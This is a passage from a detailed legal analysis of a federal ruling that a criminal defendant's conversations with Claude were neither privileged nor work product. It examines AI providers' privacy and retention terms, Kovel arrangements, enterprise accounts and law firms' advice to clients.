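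The Arizona House was ready to treat a chatbot's legal advice as though a lawyer had given it, but New York's legislators were considering nearly the opposite. *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026) describes a bill first introduced in April 2025, which the state senate had advanced by March 2026. It would bar companies that own, operate or deploy chatbots from giving "substantive" responses that would amount to the unauthorised practice of law if a human gave them, and would hold the operator liable because the advice did not come from a lawyer.

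Federal rulemakers have focused on a different problem, the use of AI output as evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the advisory committee decided in spring 2026 not to advance draft Rule 707, which would govern machine-generated material that resembles an expert's opinion. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on that draft and another, Rule 901(c), according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Both drafts concern what a jury may see and how far to trust it, and neither would give users a right to withhold their conversations.

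## Whether a conversation with a chatbot is confidential

Rakoff's second reason for denying the privilege was that Heppner's exchanges with Claude were not confidential. The lack of a law licence would weigh against privilege for any chatbot, but confidentiality depends on the provider and the type of account. A provider can also change its terms with a month's notice.

Under *Mejia*, a client must intend a communication to be confidential and must in fact keep it so. The Second Circuit held that an inmate could not claim privilege for a telephone call to his sister because he knew that the prison recorded his calls. Rakoff reasoned similarly about Claude. Users consent to Anthropic's privacy policy, and he cited the version that took effect on 19 February 2025. As he read it, Anthropic collects what users type and what Claude answers, trains Claude on both, and may disclose both to third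 parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities". It may also disclose them in disputes, even without a subpoena. He concluded that Heppner could have had no "reasonable expectation of confidentiality". He also cited a January 2026 ruling from the copyright litigation over ChatGPT logs, in which the court found no substantial privacy interest in conversations that users volunteer and the provider keeps.

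Rakoff wrote that the exchanges were not confidential, "not merely because" Heppner had used a third party's platform but also because of the platform's privacy policy. He did not decide whether using the platform would have been enough on its own. If it would, no contract can make conversations with a hosted chatbot confidential. Otherwise, the result depends on the policy's wording, which he summarized incompletely.

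### The archived policy and the judge's summary

Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025), in the archived version that Rakoff cited, supports what he said about collecting users' data but not what he said about training on it. It contains the promise "We will not use your Inputs or Outputs to train our models", with three exceptions. Anthropic could train on a conversation if its systems flagged it for a safety review, if the user reported it (by rating an answer, for instance), or if the user explicitly opted in. Rakoff mentioned neither the promise nor the exceptions. He may have relied on an earlier passage, which lists data from users among the sources of training material. Together, the two passages permit training only on conversations that fall within an exception, and nothing in the opinion indicates that Heppner's did.

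Rakoff's point about disclosure was stronger. Anthropic could disclose personal data, which included inputs and outputs, to regulators "as required by law", in response to their requests or to assist investigations. Rakoff left out "as required by law" when he quoted this. If those words govern the whole clause, regulators could obtain only what the law already entitled them to. The next sentence was worse for Heppner because it let Anthropic disclose data to third parties "in connection with claims, disputes or litigation" where the law permitted it, not only where the law required it. Rakoff's remark about subpoenas is a fair reading of that sentence.

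Some commentary goes further than the judge did. Bloomberg Law says Claude's terms "expressly disclaimed any confidentiality", but the policy's sections on collection, use and disclosure contain no such disclaimer. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic promises to maintain security measures against unauthorised disclosure.

It is also unclear which version of the policy applied, because Rakoff dated the exchanges only to 2025, after the grand jury subpoena. Anthropic's changelog, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, lists a minor revision on 1 May 2025 and a much larger one first scheduled for 28 September and then moved to 8 October. From that date Anthropic could train on consumer chats if the user allowed it, and would keep those chats for five years. The promise not to train therefore covered Heppner by default if he did his work over the summer, but depended on his settings if he did it in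 the last weeks before his indictment on 28 October.

The law firms Cahill, in *SDNY Judge Finds Criminal Defendant's Case Strategy Communications with Gen AI Tool*, and Cleary Gottlieb both note that Rakoff did not consider an opt-out from training. For most of 2025, though, Anthropic did not train on ordinary Claude chats unless the user opted in. A later litigant would do well to give the judge the exact version of the policy in force and a record of the account's settings. Heppner's side filed no written brief, where it could have provided both.

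### Consumer terms now

Anthropic announced the new training rule in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). It applies to the Free, Pro and Max plans and excludes business, government and education services. The company presents training as something users may choose to allow, but the policy allows it by default. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, under both the January and the July 2026 versions Anthropic may train on inputs and outputs "unless you opt out through your account settings". Someone who has never opened those settings could reasonably be unsure whether training is on or off by default.

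Even after a user opts out, Anthropic uses conversations that its systems flag for safety review or that the user reports. Its help page *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) says that it does not use incognito chats to improve Claude, even when the account allows training. But the company stores a whole conversation for up to five years if the user rates an answer with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, as a client might do after a poor answer about a possible defence.

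Anthropic changed its disclosure terms on 8 July 2026, in what PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* calls the most substantive revision since September 2025. The new terms replace the clause on claims, disputes or litigation that Rakoff quoted. Anthropic now needs a good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary for one of several purposes, including complying with legal process and preventing serious harm. This standard is tighter, but the purposes also include addressing "fraud or other illegal activity", and the clause now names law enforcement among the recipients. A defendant in Heppner's position would gain little from the change, since prosecutors were investigating him for fraud.

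OpenAI's consumer terms for ChatGPT are broadly similar. The company may train on chats unless the user turns the setting off, it normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, and it may disclose user data to authorities to meet legal demands or address illegal activity. A court can override the deletion schedule, as the May 2025 preservation order did.

### Email and cloud storage

The main objection to Rakoff's reasoning is that email and cloud services have similar terms, yet using them does not destroy privilege. An article in Lawfare criticises him for treating Anthropic's policy as decisive when courts already have a way to judge whether sharing documents with an outside service ends confidentiality. Privileged documents that a law firm or company stores in the cloud remain privileged as long as the platform facilitates legal services and the vendor takes reasonable steps to keep them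 confidential. The article cites the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 477R, which permits lawyers to send client information over the internet if they make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access. If a provider's right to disclose were enough to end confidentiality, much of the email between clients and lawyers would not be privileged, and courts do not take that view.

New York settled the question for email by statute. Under section 4548 of its Civil Practice Law and Rules, a communication does not lose its privilege merely because it is electronic or because people "necessary for the delivery or facilitation" of it may have access to it. The statute did not bind Rakoff in a federal prosecution, but it shows how New York's legislature has handled the same kind of access.

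A decision that did bind Rakoff supports a similar conclusion. According to an excerpt on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the Second Circuit held in *United States v. Maher* that Google's terms of service, under which the company "may" review users' content, had not ended a user's reasonable expectation of privacy against the government. The court adopted the reasoning of *United States v. Warshak*, a Sixth Circuit case in which the government had compelled an internet provider to hand over a customer's emails without a warrant. The Fourth Circuit agreed in 2026, in *United States v. Lowers*. Rakoff cited none of these cases.

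These cases are not direct authority on privilege, because they decide when the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant, and the agents who searched Heppner's home had one. A person can have a strong expectation of privacy in papers that no privilege covers. The party claiming privilege must also prove that it applies, and courts read privilege narrowly. Still, each test depends on what a reasonable person would expect after accepting a company's standard terms. It would be odd if the company's reserved right to disclose left that expectation intact against a police officer but destroyed it when the person was preparing to consult a lawyer. *Maher* and the practice on email together make a good case that merely reserving a right to disclose, which the company may never use, should not be enough to defeat confidentiality.

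*Maher* leaves open whether broader terms would change the result. The Second Circuit limited its holding to Google's particular terms and followed *Warshak* at least for reservations phrased as what a provider "may" do. Some of Anthropic's current wording is firmer. The company "will" use flagged conversations to improve its models even after a user opts out of training.

### Training and human reviewers

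One reply to the email objection is that an email provider delivers the client's message to the lawyer, which makes its access "necessary" under the New York statute. Anthropic received Heppner's text so that Claude could answer it, and nothing reached Quinn Emanuel until Heppner sent the reports separately. This difference is real, but it is unrelated to the privacy policy. It depends on whether Claude was the recipient, which is already the dispute about Rakoff's first ground.

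Training is a better reason to doubt that a conversation with a chatbot is confidential. A company that trains on a client's letter, rather than just storing it, uses the contents to build a product for other customers, and the model might reproduce part of the text. A user who leaves the training setting on has therefore agreed to more than storage and transmission. This makes Rakoff's conclusion easier to defend for a consumer account with training on than it was for Heppner, whose default for most of 2025 was no training. Even with training on, the argument is incomplete, because software adjusts the model's numerical settings and no person learns the client's secret unless the model reproduces it.

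Human review does not have this gap, because a reviewer who opens a flagged conversation learns what the client wrote. The archived policy gave Heppner notice that Anthropic might flag conversations for review. But Google's terms in *Maher* also provided for review, so review of chats differs from review of email only in degree. A court would want to know how often staff read chats, what triggers a review and what duties of secrecy the reviewers have. Rakoff had no evidence on these questions and did not ask for any.

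Privacy suits against OpenAI in 2026 may produce findings on whether users consented to disclosure. Users complain that human reviewers read their ChatGPT conversations, and the company answers that they agreed to this. If that defence succeeds, it would weaken any ChatGPT user's later claim of privilege, because Rakoff counted a similar agreement against Heppner. If the users instead prove that they never agreed, they will have some support for claiming that they expected confidentiality, since a client does not ordinarily lose privilege when a stranger reads a letter without permission. Either way, a finding about consent under OpenAI's terms would not settle what Anthropic's users had accepted.

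### A lawyer's advice, and notes for a lawyer

Rakoff also used the privacy policy to support footnote 3, in which he found that Heppner had waived any privilege in his lawyers' information by typing it into Claude. Because of the policy, he wrote, Heppner had no reason to expect that the inputs would go no further. (Some of that information may never have been privileged. If counsel had only passed on the date of a hearing, there was nothing to waive.)

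This short footnote could hurt clients more than the rest of the confidentiality ruling. If a court finds that a client waived privilege in a lawyer's advice, the opponent may ask for that advice as well as the chatbot exchange. The Second Circuit limited such requests in *In re von Bulow* (1987), after Claus von Bülow's lawyer published a book about his case that described privileged conversations. The court held that publication waived the privilege only for what the book revealed, not for the rest of those conversations. By the same rule, a client who pastes one paragraph of a lawyer's letter into a chatbot should keep the privilege in the other paragraphs, at least if the client does not later rely on the pasted paragraph in court. Work product would be even better protected, because it is harder to waive.

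The email objection is especially strong against the footnote. A client who forwards the lawyer's letter to a personal webmail account has also put privileged advice on a company's servers, under terms that let the company disclose it in some circumstances. Rakoff did not explain why sharing the advice with Claude waives the privilege but forwarding it to webmail doesn't. He could have answered that Heppner asked Claude to work on the advice, whereas a mail provider only stores it, but then the privacy policy would add little to the argument.

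For notes that a client writes for a lawyer, Rakoff cited *United States v. DeFonte*, a case about an inmate's journal. The Second Circuit thought the privilege covers an outline of what a client wants to discuss with counsel and later does discuss. Heppner's reports look much like such an outline, and Rakoff distinguished them only because Heppner had shared them with Claude first.

A client who writes a timeline of events on paper for a lawyer has a good claim to privilege under *DeFonte*. If the client types the same timeline into Claude and asks it to put the dates in order, Rakoff would treat the typed version as disclosed before the lawyer saw it. He would presumably also hold that typing it waived the privilege in the handwritten page. The timeline contains the same facts and serves the same purpose in both cases, so the result depends entirely on whether using Claude amounts to sharing.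 If a later court accepts the comparison with cloud storage, Rakoff's distinction from *DeFonte* fails too.

### How the result varies with the account

Rakoff found that the conversations were not confidential because Heppner sent the text to a third party's platform, Anthropic trained on it, and Anthropic could disclose it. The table shows how far each reason applies under Anthropic's current terms, under typical business arrangements, and when the model runs on the user's own machine.

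| Arrangement | What the provider may do with the text | Which reasons survive |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer account, training on | Keep it for five years, train on it, disclose it under the privacy policy | All three |
| Consumer account, training off | Keep it for a time and disclose it under the policy; train only on flagged or reported chats | Platform and disclosure; little of the training reason |
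| Enterprise contract | Whatever the contract permits | Platform; the others only if the contract has similar terms |
| Zero data retention | Process it without storing it afterwards, with exceptions | Platform; little of the disclosure reason |
| Model on the user's own computer | Nothing | None, unless the software itself counts as a third party |

Even the most restrictive contract a company can buy addresses only confidentiality, one of the three elements of *Mejia*. It does not affect Rakoff's other two grounds, that Claude is not an attorney and that Heppner did not go to it for legal advice.

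Turning training off helps less than much of the advice about *Heppner* suggests. A consumer account with training off today has roughly the same terms that the February 2025 policy gave everyone by default, and Rakoff denied privilege relying on that policy. A client could argue that Rakoff misread the policy and would have ruled differently had he noticed its promise not to train. That is a fair argument for rejecting this part of *Heppner*, but it does not distinguish the client's case from Heppner's.

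An enterprise contract changes the evidence more. The archived policy Rakoff relied on did not apply where Anthropic processed data for business customers, and the July 2026 version likewise refers to their separate agreements, so a judge would have to read the contract instead. If it forbids training on the conversations and limits disclosure to what the law compels, they are about as confidential as documents in commercial cloud storage. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists non-public tools and other providers' policies among the questions Rakoff left open. Bloomberg Law is right that his reasoning "reaches well beyond those facts", but mainly because of his remark about third-party platforms, which he did not develop.

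An enterprise account protects the company's confidential information better than the employee's. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic may link an account opened with a work email address to the employer's enterprise account. If an employee uses such an account to prepare for a meeting with a personal lawyer, the employer may be able to read what the employee writes.

Under zero data retention, the provider does not store prompts and answers after processing them. This leaves the provider little to disclose, but there are exceptions, which have changed during 2026. From 9 June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required 30 days' storage for its most capable models on every platform, including for customers who had zero retention, so that the company could detect attacks that become visible only across many requests. Staff could read a conversation only if Anthropic's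 systems flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing, and Anthropic recorded each access in a log that reviewers could not alter.

Less than three months later, Anthropic changed course. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), dated 1 September, it announced a system that stores the data in a cloud the customer controls, and offered eligible customers zero retention on two of the affected models in the meantime. The public beta opened in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system in which customers encrypt the data with their own keys and automated systems scan it for misuse. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the content, and Anthropic does not train on it. Those terms almost completely answer the points about training and human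 reviewers. A lawyer relying on them would still need to establish which terms applied on the day of the conversation, since a chat from July 2026 could have had quite different protection from one in December.

If a model runs on the user's own computer, no company receives the text. Rakoff's only reason for treating Heppner's reports differently from a client's notes would then not apply, and *DeFonte* should help a client who used the model to prepare to talk to a lawyer. The opinion's wording could still count against the client, because Rakoff described the third party as "Claude", and in the footnote as "Claude and Anthropic", as though the software itself could receive a secret. That is hard to defend when there is nobody behind the program who could pass the secret on. The client would still need to check that the program does not send text elsewhere, for example to run a web search.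 Agents with a warrant could still take the computer, so the client would need the privilege claim to succeed.

### The Justice Department's view of missing records

A company that chooses zero retention for confidentiality may have to justify that choice to prosecutors. On 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memorandum on how prosecutors should assess corporate compliance programmes, the internal controls companies use to try to prevent and detect wrongdoing. Prosecutors consider these programmes when deciding how to treat a company under investigation. The Department of Justice (2026) said the guidance covers companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", the administration's official term for AI.

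According to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* (Robinson, 2026), the memorandum says prosecutors are to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the instructions, decisions and warnings that people gave, and of what the system then did. Blanche used zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should check is reasonable, given the risks of the particular use and whether the company kept other evidence. Prosecutors are also to ask whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

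The memorandum does not forbid zero retention. It creates no new legal obligations and prescribes no method of keeping records, and *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department disclaimed any role as a "general regulator" of AI. The memorandum mostly concerns systems that act for a company. Robinson's example is an agent that reprices a supplier's contract and books the order overnight. A company could keep full logs of such transactions and still use zero retention for the conversations in which its lawyers test legal arguments. A company that used zero retention for everything would find that choice much harder to explain.

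Retention and privilege are separate questions. A company can keep a privileged conversation and refuse to hand it over, as it can with its lawyers' letters. Storage under the customer's own control, as in Anthropic's new system, suits both confidentiality and record-keeping fairly well, because the provider holds no copy and the company can still show what happened. But the company then has every exchange on file, including those in which employees asked a chatbot whether something they had already done was legal. If a court follows *Heppner* on those exchanges, the company will have to produce them.

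## Whether the client sought legal advice, and what a lawyer's direction changes

Even a confidential conversation is privileged only if its purpose is to get legal advice. Rakoff's third reason for refusing the privilege was that Heppner had not gone to Claude for that purpose. He wrote that this reason "perhaps presents a closer call" than the other two, because the defence maintained that Heppner had used Claude in order to talk to his lawyers.

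Rakoff did not find that account false, but he held that because the lawyers had neither suggested nor directed the use of Claude, the issue was whether Heppner "intended to obtain legal advice from Claude". He then pointed out that Claude disclaims giving legal advice.

Heppner could not have won on the question of whether he sought legal advice from Claude. If he did, his claim failed on the first ground because Claude is not a lawyer, and if he did not, he lacked the necessary purpose. He could only have helped his case by arguing that he wanted advice from Quinn Emanuel and used Claude to prepare for getting it, but Rakoff thought he could not rely on that argument without an instruction from the firm. The third ground therefore depends on whether counsel directed him to use Claude.

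It is not obvious why a lawyer's direction should matter so much. A client who lists questions the night before meeting a lawyer also acts unprompted, but still wants the lawyer's advice. The third element of *Mejia* does not include direction. But an instruction is good evidence of purpose, and without one a court may have little more than the word of the party who wants to withhold the documents.

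Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* (2026), by the former prosecutor Justin Lugar, attributes to the government the simpler argument that counsel could not have directed Heppner because he had not yet hired a defence lawyer. That fits badly with the opinion, in which O'Neil mentions information the firm had given Heppner during "our representation".

### What the disclaimer proves

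The disclaimer came from the government's exhibit, in which Claude declined to give prosecutors "formal legal advice or recommendations" and suggested a qualified attorney. Rakoff did not cite any similar warning in Heppner's exchanges with Claude.

A chatbot can also say it does not give legal advice and then give it. If a junior lawyer had written the reports on Heppner's possible defences, nobody would have doubted that they were legal advice. Claude's answer to a general question about whether it can act as a lawyer does not show what it will write when a user describes a transaction and asks for the best defence.

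According to A&O Shearman, the government's motion also relied on Anthropic's policies. EDRM's *A.I. Documents Deemed Not Privileged* (2026) explains the argument that the exchanges cannot have been for legal advice because the terms of service disclaim any attorney-client relationship. But a company includes such a term for its own reasons, such as limiting liability and complying with rules against practising law without a licence, which have nothing to do with what a particular user wanted. The term is better evidence on the first ground, because someone who has read it can hardly claim to have mistaken Claude for a lawyer. As for purpose, Claude's suggestion to see an attorney is consistent with O'Neil's account, in which Heppner was preparing to do so.

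If the disclaimer were decisive, a client's privilege could depend on wording that a software company chose to protect itself. Bloomberg Law's Lugar lists the effect of such disclaimers among the questions courts have not yet answered.

### Sending the documents to counsel

Heppner gave the reports to his lawyers, but Rakoff wrote that unprivileged communications are not "alchemically changed" into privileged ones when a client shares them with counsel. He cited *Gould v. Mitsui*, a 1987 Second Circuit decision.

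Gould, a maker of copper foil technology, believed that a former employee had sold its trade secrets abroad. It subpoenaed a law firm that had represented two of the Japanese companies involved. The trial judge quashed the subpoena without giving reasons. Mahoney (1987), in *Gould Incorporated v. Mitsui Mining & Smelting Co Ltd*, sent the case back because the appeals court could not review an unexplained order. To guide the trial judge, he distinguished the firm's communications with its clients about legal advice, which were privileged, from other papers the clients had given it. Papers that "would not be privileged if they remained in the clients' hands" did not become privileged when the clients gave them to the firm.

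The rule in *Gould* is sound, since otherwise a company could shield its ledgers from disclosure by sending them to its lawyers. But it applies only to documents that were unprivileged to begin with. If the AI Documents were outlines for a meeting with counsel, of the kind treated as privileged in *DeFonte*, their privilege did not depend on Heppner sharing them. The rule defeats the argument that sharing created the privilege, but it does not resolve O'Neil's better argument, which was about Heppner's purpose when he typed.

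### The accountant in *Kovel*

In explaining his third ground, Rakoff also said that if counsel had directed its use, Claude "might arguably" have functioned like a highly trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent. He was alluding to *United States v. Kovel*, after which the Kovel arrangement is named. In such an arrangement, a non-lawyer helps a lawyer advise a client and the privilege still applies.

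Kovel was a former tax agent who worked for a tax law firm. A grand jury was investigating one of the firm's clients, Hopps, and wanted to know what Hopps had told Kovel. Kovel refused to answer, and the trial judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt. On appeal, Kovel argued that everything a client told a law firm's employee was privileged, while the government argued that nothing a client told an accountant was.

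Friendly (1961), in *United States v. Kovel*, rejected both positions and reasoned from the case of a client who speaks a foreign language. The privilege holds whether the client or the lawyer supplies the interpreter, even if the lawyer has the interpreter interview the client alone and report a summary. Accounting is a foreign language to many lawyers, so an accountant may play the same part in a complicated tax case. The client can even tell the accountant the story first, if the lawyer has engaged the accountant and told the client to do so. But the client must be seeking the lawyer's advice; if the client wants the accountant's own advice, Friendly wrote, "no privilege exists".

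Friendly also described a client much like Heppner, who talks to his own accountant first and later consults a lawyer about the same matter. That client's conversation with the accountant is not privileged. Friendly conceded that the line might look arbitrary, and said judges would "scarcely be able to leave the decision of such cases to computers".

A footnote in *Kovel* left open whether the privilege covers a client who speaks to an accountant so that the accountant can pass the information to the lawyer. This is the closest *Kovel* comes to O'Neil's argument, and Rakoff did not discuss the footnote. The argument would have been hard to win. McGuireWoods (2025) reports that the privilege covers a client's own helpers only when the client needs them to communicate with the lawyer, which usually means translators. Heppner, a financier who was already talking to his lawyers, did not obviously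 need such help.

The appeals court did not decide whether Hopps's conversations with Kovel were privileged. The record did not show why Hopps had talked to Kovel rather than a lawyer, so the court set aside the contempt judgment and sent the case back for more evidence.

### Two limits on Kovel arrangements

In *United States v. Adlman* (1995), the Second Circuit rejected a privilege claim for lack of evidence. Monroe Adlman, a lawyer and the vice president for taxes at Sequa Corporation, asked Sequa's auditors, Arthur Andersen, for a memorandum on a proposed restructuring. The tax authorities demanded the drafts, according to Judge Leval's opinion. The court accepted that an accounting firm's advice could fall within *Kovel*, but upheld the trial judge's finding that Adlman had not proved that this advice did. A dissenting judge in a later appeal, in a passage reproduced by the legal research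 service Alexi, blamed the failure on the company's records, which did not separate this consultation from Sequa's ordinary business with its accountants. Rakoff cited *Adlman* for his remark about agents, so his main authority is a case in which the claim failed.

Another opinion by Leval, *United States v. Ackert* (1999, reproduced on FindLaw), is a bigger obstacle to claiming privilege for chatbot conversations. David Ackert, an investment banker at Goldman Sachs, had pitched a tax-saving investment to Paramount. Paramount's tax counsel then met him several times to learn how the deal would work. The court assumed that the lawyer needed these conversations to advise the company, but still held that they were not privileged. Ackert had supplied information that Paramount did not have, rather than translating what Paramount told its lawyer.

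### Whether a chatbot could be the lawyer's agent

Under *Ackert*, some of what chatbots do resembles an interpreter's work and some does not. A chatbot that turns a client's eight years of bank transfers into a dated chronology comes close, because it helps the lawyer follow the client's own information. It should not matter that a paralegal could have done the same, because Friendly required only that the accountant be "necessary, or at least highly useful" to the consultation.

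If the client then asks which defences fit those transfers, the chatbot supplies law and arguments that the client did not have. *Ackert* and Friendly's exclusion of advice from someone other than the lawyer both count against protecting that answer. Lawyers also do not need an interpreter to understand the law. O'Neil's statements are evidence of both uses, since he told prosecutors that Heppner was consolidating his thoughts and told the judge that the reports outlined legal arguments. A court might have to review such a session prompt by prompt.

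Bloomberg Law's Lugar suggests that an AI tool used at a lawyer's direction could process complex data, organise documents and summarise regulatory changes over time. The first two tasks fit *Kovel* if the material comes from the client. Summarising regulatory changes looks more like what Ackert did for Paramount's lawyer.

The remark is also in some tension with Rakoff's first ground. Two pages earlier, he had written that every claim of privilege fails because Claude is not an attorney, but that reason does not defeat every claim if a lawyer's instruction could bring Claude within the privilege. The two passages are compatible only if the first ground means that Claude is neither an attorney nor an attorney's agent.

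The remark did not affect the ruling, because Heppner's lawyers had conceded that they did not tell him to use the chatbot. Rakoff was discussing a hypothetical, and his wording commits him to very little. Some commentators have read more into it. Lugar calls it an invitation, and Ogletree writes that Rakoff acknowledged the outcome might well differ with an enterprise-grade tool, though the opinion does not mention enterprise tools.

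Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (December 2026) reported a ruling on prompts that an expert witness's team had used to choose which documents she would review. A district judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, which the rules require a party to disclose. No complete record of the prompts existed. The decision does not test Rakoff's remark, because a witness who gives opinions in court has to disclose their basis, whereas a Kovel agent assists the lawyer without testifying. But it means a lawyer cannot assume that prompts will stay private just because the lawyer hired the person using the AI.

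### One client in five situations

Suppose a hospital purchasing manager learns that prosecutors are investigating payments she received from a supplier. She has hired a lawyer. She gives a chatbot her bank records and asks it to put the payments in date order and list what she should ask the lawyer.

Suppose she does this on her own initiative, on a consumer account, and tells nobody. Under Rakoff's reasoning, she fails all three elements of *Mejia*. No attorney took part, the provider's terms defeat confidentiality, and because her lawyer didn't instruct her to use the chatbot, the court would ask whether she wanted legal advice from the chatbot itself. Her request for questions to put to the lawyer is better evidence of purpose than Heppner had, because it is in the chat itself. A court that treats the exchange as note-taking could rely on that request, but one that follows *Heppner* would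 not.

If she later emails the chat to her lawyer and asks for advice, the email meets all three elements of privilege. Under *Gould*, forwarding the chat does not make the copy on her laptop privileged. Prosecutors who seize the laptop can read the chat, but not her message to the lawyer or the lawyer's reply.

Suppose the lawyer had told her beforehand to prepare a chronology with the chatbot and send it over, and she used her consumer account. She is then seeking the lawyer's advice, which meets the third element. *Kovel* also supports an argument on the first, since ordering payments by date is a kind of interpretation. That argument has a gap, because Friendly had in mind an accountant whom the lawyer engaged, and here the client used her own chatbot account. Confidentiality is the larger problem. Rakoff's hypothetical changed only the instruction, so read literally, it might have covered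 even Claude's consumer service. Debevoise reads him as also assuming that the exchange was confidential, which is the safer reading because *Kovel* requires the client to speak in confidence.

The manager's position is strongest if the lawyer gives the same instruction and also provides an enterprise account whose contract bars training and limits disclosure. She then has a respectable argument on every element, at least for the chronology. If she also asks whether the payments were kickbacks, *Ackert* makes privilege for that exchange doubtful, even on the enterprise account. The account should come from her own lawyer, not the hospital. Three Milbank lawyers warn in Bloomberg Law that an employer controls the data on its own chatbot and any privilege in it. They advise the personal lawyer to choose which documents go into the tool and to make sure that every output comes back to the lawyer.

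Suppose that no investigation has begun and the manager asks the hospital's in-house legal chatbot whether she may accept a supplier's invitation. Any privilege belongs to the hospital, which could waive it and give the chat to prosecutors. The Milbank lawyers think the hospital could make a plausible claim if its legal department controls the chatbot and receives summaries of the questions for follow-up. *Kovel* partly supports them. Friendly allowed a lawyer to send clients to an accountant "either in the specific case or generally", and compared such a conversation to an interview with a law firm's clerk. A chatbot that takes down the manager's account for a lawyer to answer resembles that clerk. If the chatbot answers her and no lawyer follows up, the advice is the chatbot's, and confidentiality alone will not make the chat privileged. Companies buy these systems largely so that lawyers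 need not answer routine questions, and that use has the weakest claim to privilege.

### Law firms' warnings and a line for the prompt

More than a dozen large American law firms have advised clients on how to keep their AI chats out of court, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers should alert clients that AI prompts can be used in court*. One firm now states in a client contract that sharing a lawyer's advice or communications with a chatbot could end the privilege. In *Loose AI Prompts Sink Ships*, Schlissel and Caffarone (2026) recommend that lawyers put warnings in engagement letters and email signatures, read the privacy policies of the tools they use, and tell clients to switch off AI notetakers during confidential calls.

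These warnings protect clients who follow them but could hurt a client who doesn't. If a lawyer warns in the engagement letter that using chatbots endangers the privilege, and the client pastes the lawyer's advice into one a week later, the client will have a much harder time arguing that they reasonably expected confidentiality.

The Milbank lawyers advise companies to presume that products sold as "team", "pro" or "starter" are inadequate for legal work, because consumer terms may govern them. They say an in-house chatbot should open with a notice that it is a company tool, that the company holds any privilege and that employees must not use it for personal legal matters. They suggest discarding chats after, for example, 21 days, unless the employee has a duty to preserve evidence. They admit that all these boundaries are "untested". The New York State Bar Association followed with its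 *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its delegates approved on 31 October. The guidelines cover confidentiality and what lawyers should tell clients about AI.

Debevoise suggested that a client or other non-lawyer who uses AI on a lawyer's instructions should say so in the prompt, with a line such as "I am doing this research at the direction of counsel for [X] litigation". The firm advises documenting the context accurately, which assumes that the lawyer really has given an instruction.

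The line in the prompt has little weight by itself, because it is only the client's statement. Lawyers have long used a similar document, the Kovel letter, in which a law firm engages an accountant and sets out the tasks. Morvillo Abramowitz (2002) wrote that courts look past such letters to the substance of the relationship, but that a missing letter can be "devastating" when the accountant's role is unclear. *Adlman* supports the second point. The line in the prompt is at least written at the moment of use, and it might alert someone reviewing seized files to a possible privilege claim. An email from the lawyer would be far better evidence if it were sent before the client opened the chatbot and named the task and the account to use.

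If Heppner had falsely typed that a lawyer directed his chats, it would have been worse than typing nothing. O'Neil's concession would have contradicted the claim, and prosecutors would have had a misleading statement in the defendant's own words. Prosecutors have treated sham privilege claims as part of a crime before. Law Journal Newsletters (2006) reports that the tax-shelter indictment of people connected with the accounting firm KPMG described a supposed Kovel arrangement in which KPMG's clients would hire a law firm, which would then hire KPMG. Prosecutors alleged that the defendants had used the privilege to hide communications it did not cover.

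## Why the judge also refused work-product protection

Heppner's lawyers also claimed work-product protection, which does not require communication with a lawyer. It covers material prepared for litigation, so a judge could have accepted all of Rakoff's reasons for denying privilege and still kept the AI Documents from prosecutors. Rakoff denied this protection too, because he thought it covers lawyers' work and Heppner had worked alone.

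### A tugboat and a bank robbery

In 1938 the first Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gave each side in a lawsuit broad access to what the other side knew. They had no exemption for trial preparation, and judges disagreed about whether to create one. Blasie (2018), in *The Uncertain Foundation of Work Product*, traces how the disagreement reached the Supreme Court after a tugboat capsized and five seamen died. The owners and their insurer hired a lawyer, Fortenbaugh, who interviewed the survivors and wrote memoranda of some of the interviews. In a suit over one of the deaths, the plaintiff demanded the witnesses' statements and the memoranda. Fortenbaugh and his clients refused, and the trial court held them in contempt.

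The Supreme Court sided with Fortenbaugh in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), in an opinion by Justice Murphy. Although the Court did not treat the material as privileged, it held that an opponent who could question the witnesses directly had no right to a lawyer's file simply by demanding it. It reasoned that if opponents could read such files, lawyers would write less down and prepare their cases less well. The protection was qualified from the start, since an opponent could still get essential facts from the file if they were not available elsewhere.

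Most of that reasoning is about lawyers, which supports Rakoff's ruling. But at the start of the opinion, Murphy wrote more broadly of "a person's files and records", including a lawyer's, and of safeguards for "the privacy of a man's work". A lawyer had taken the statements in *Hickman*, so the Court did not have to decide whether a client's own preparation gets the same protection. In 1946 a committee had proposed a rule that would have covered writings prepared by "the adverse party, his attorney, surety, indemnitor, or agent", but the Court rejected it and addressed the problem in *Hickman* instead.

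The U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Nobles* (1975) that the work-product doctrine applies in criminal cases, where it called the doctrine's role "even more vital" than in civil ones. Nobles was on trial for bank robbery, and the case against him rested largely on two eyewitnesses. His lawyer wanted a defence investigator to testify that both had made statements to him that cast doubt on their identification of Nobles. The trial judge would allow this only if prosecutors could see the relevant parts of the investigator's report. The Supreme Court upheld the condition because the defence had waived any protection for those parts by choosing to call the investigator.

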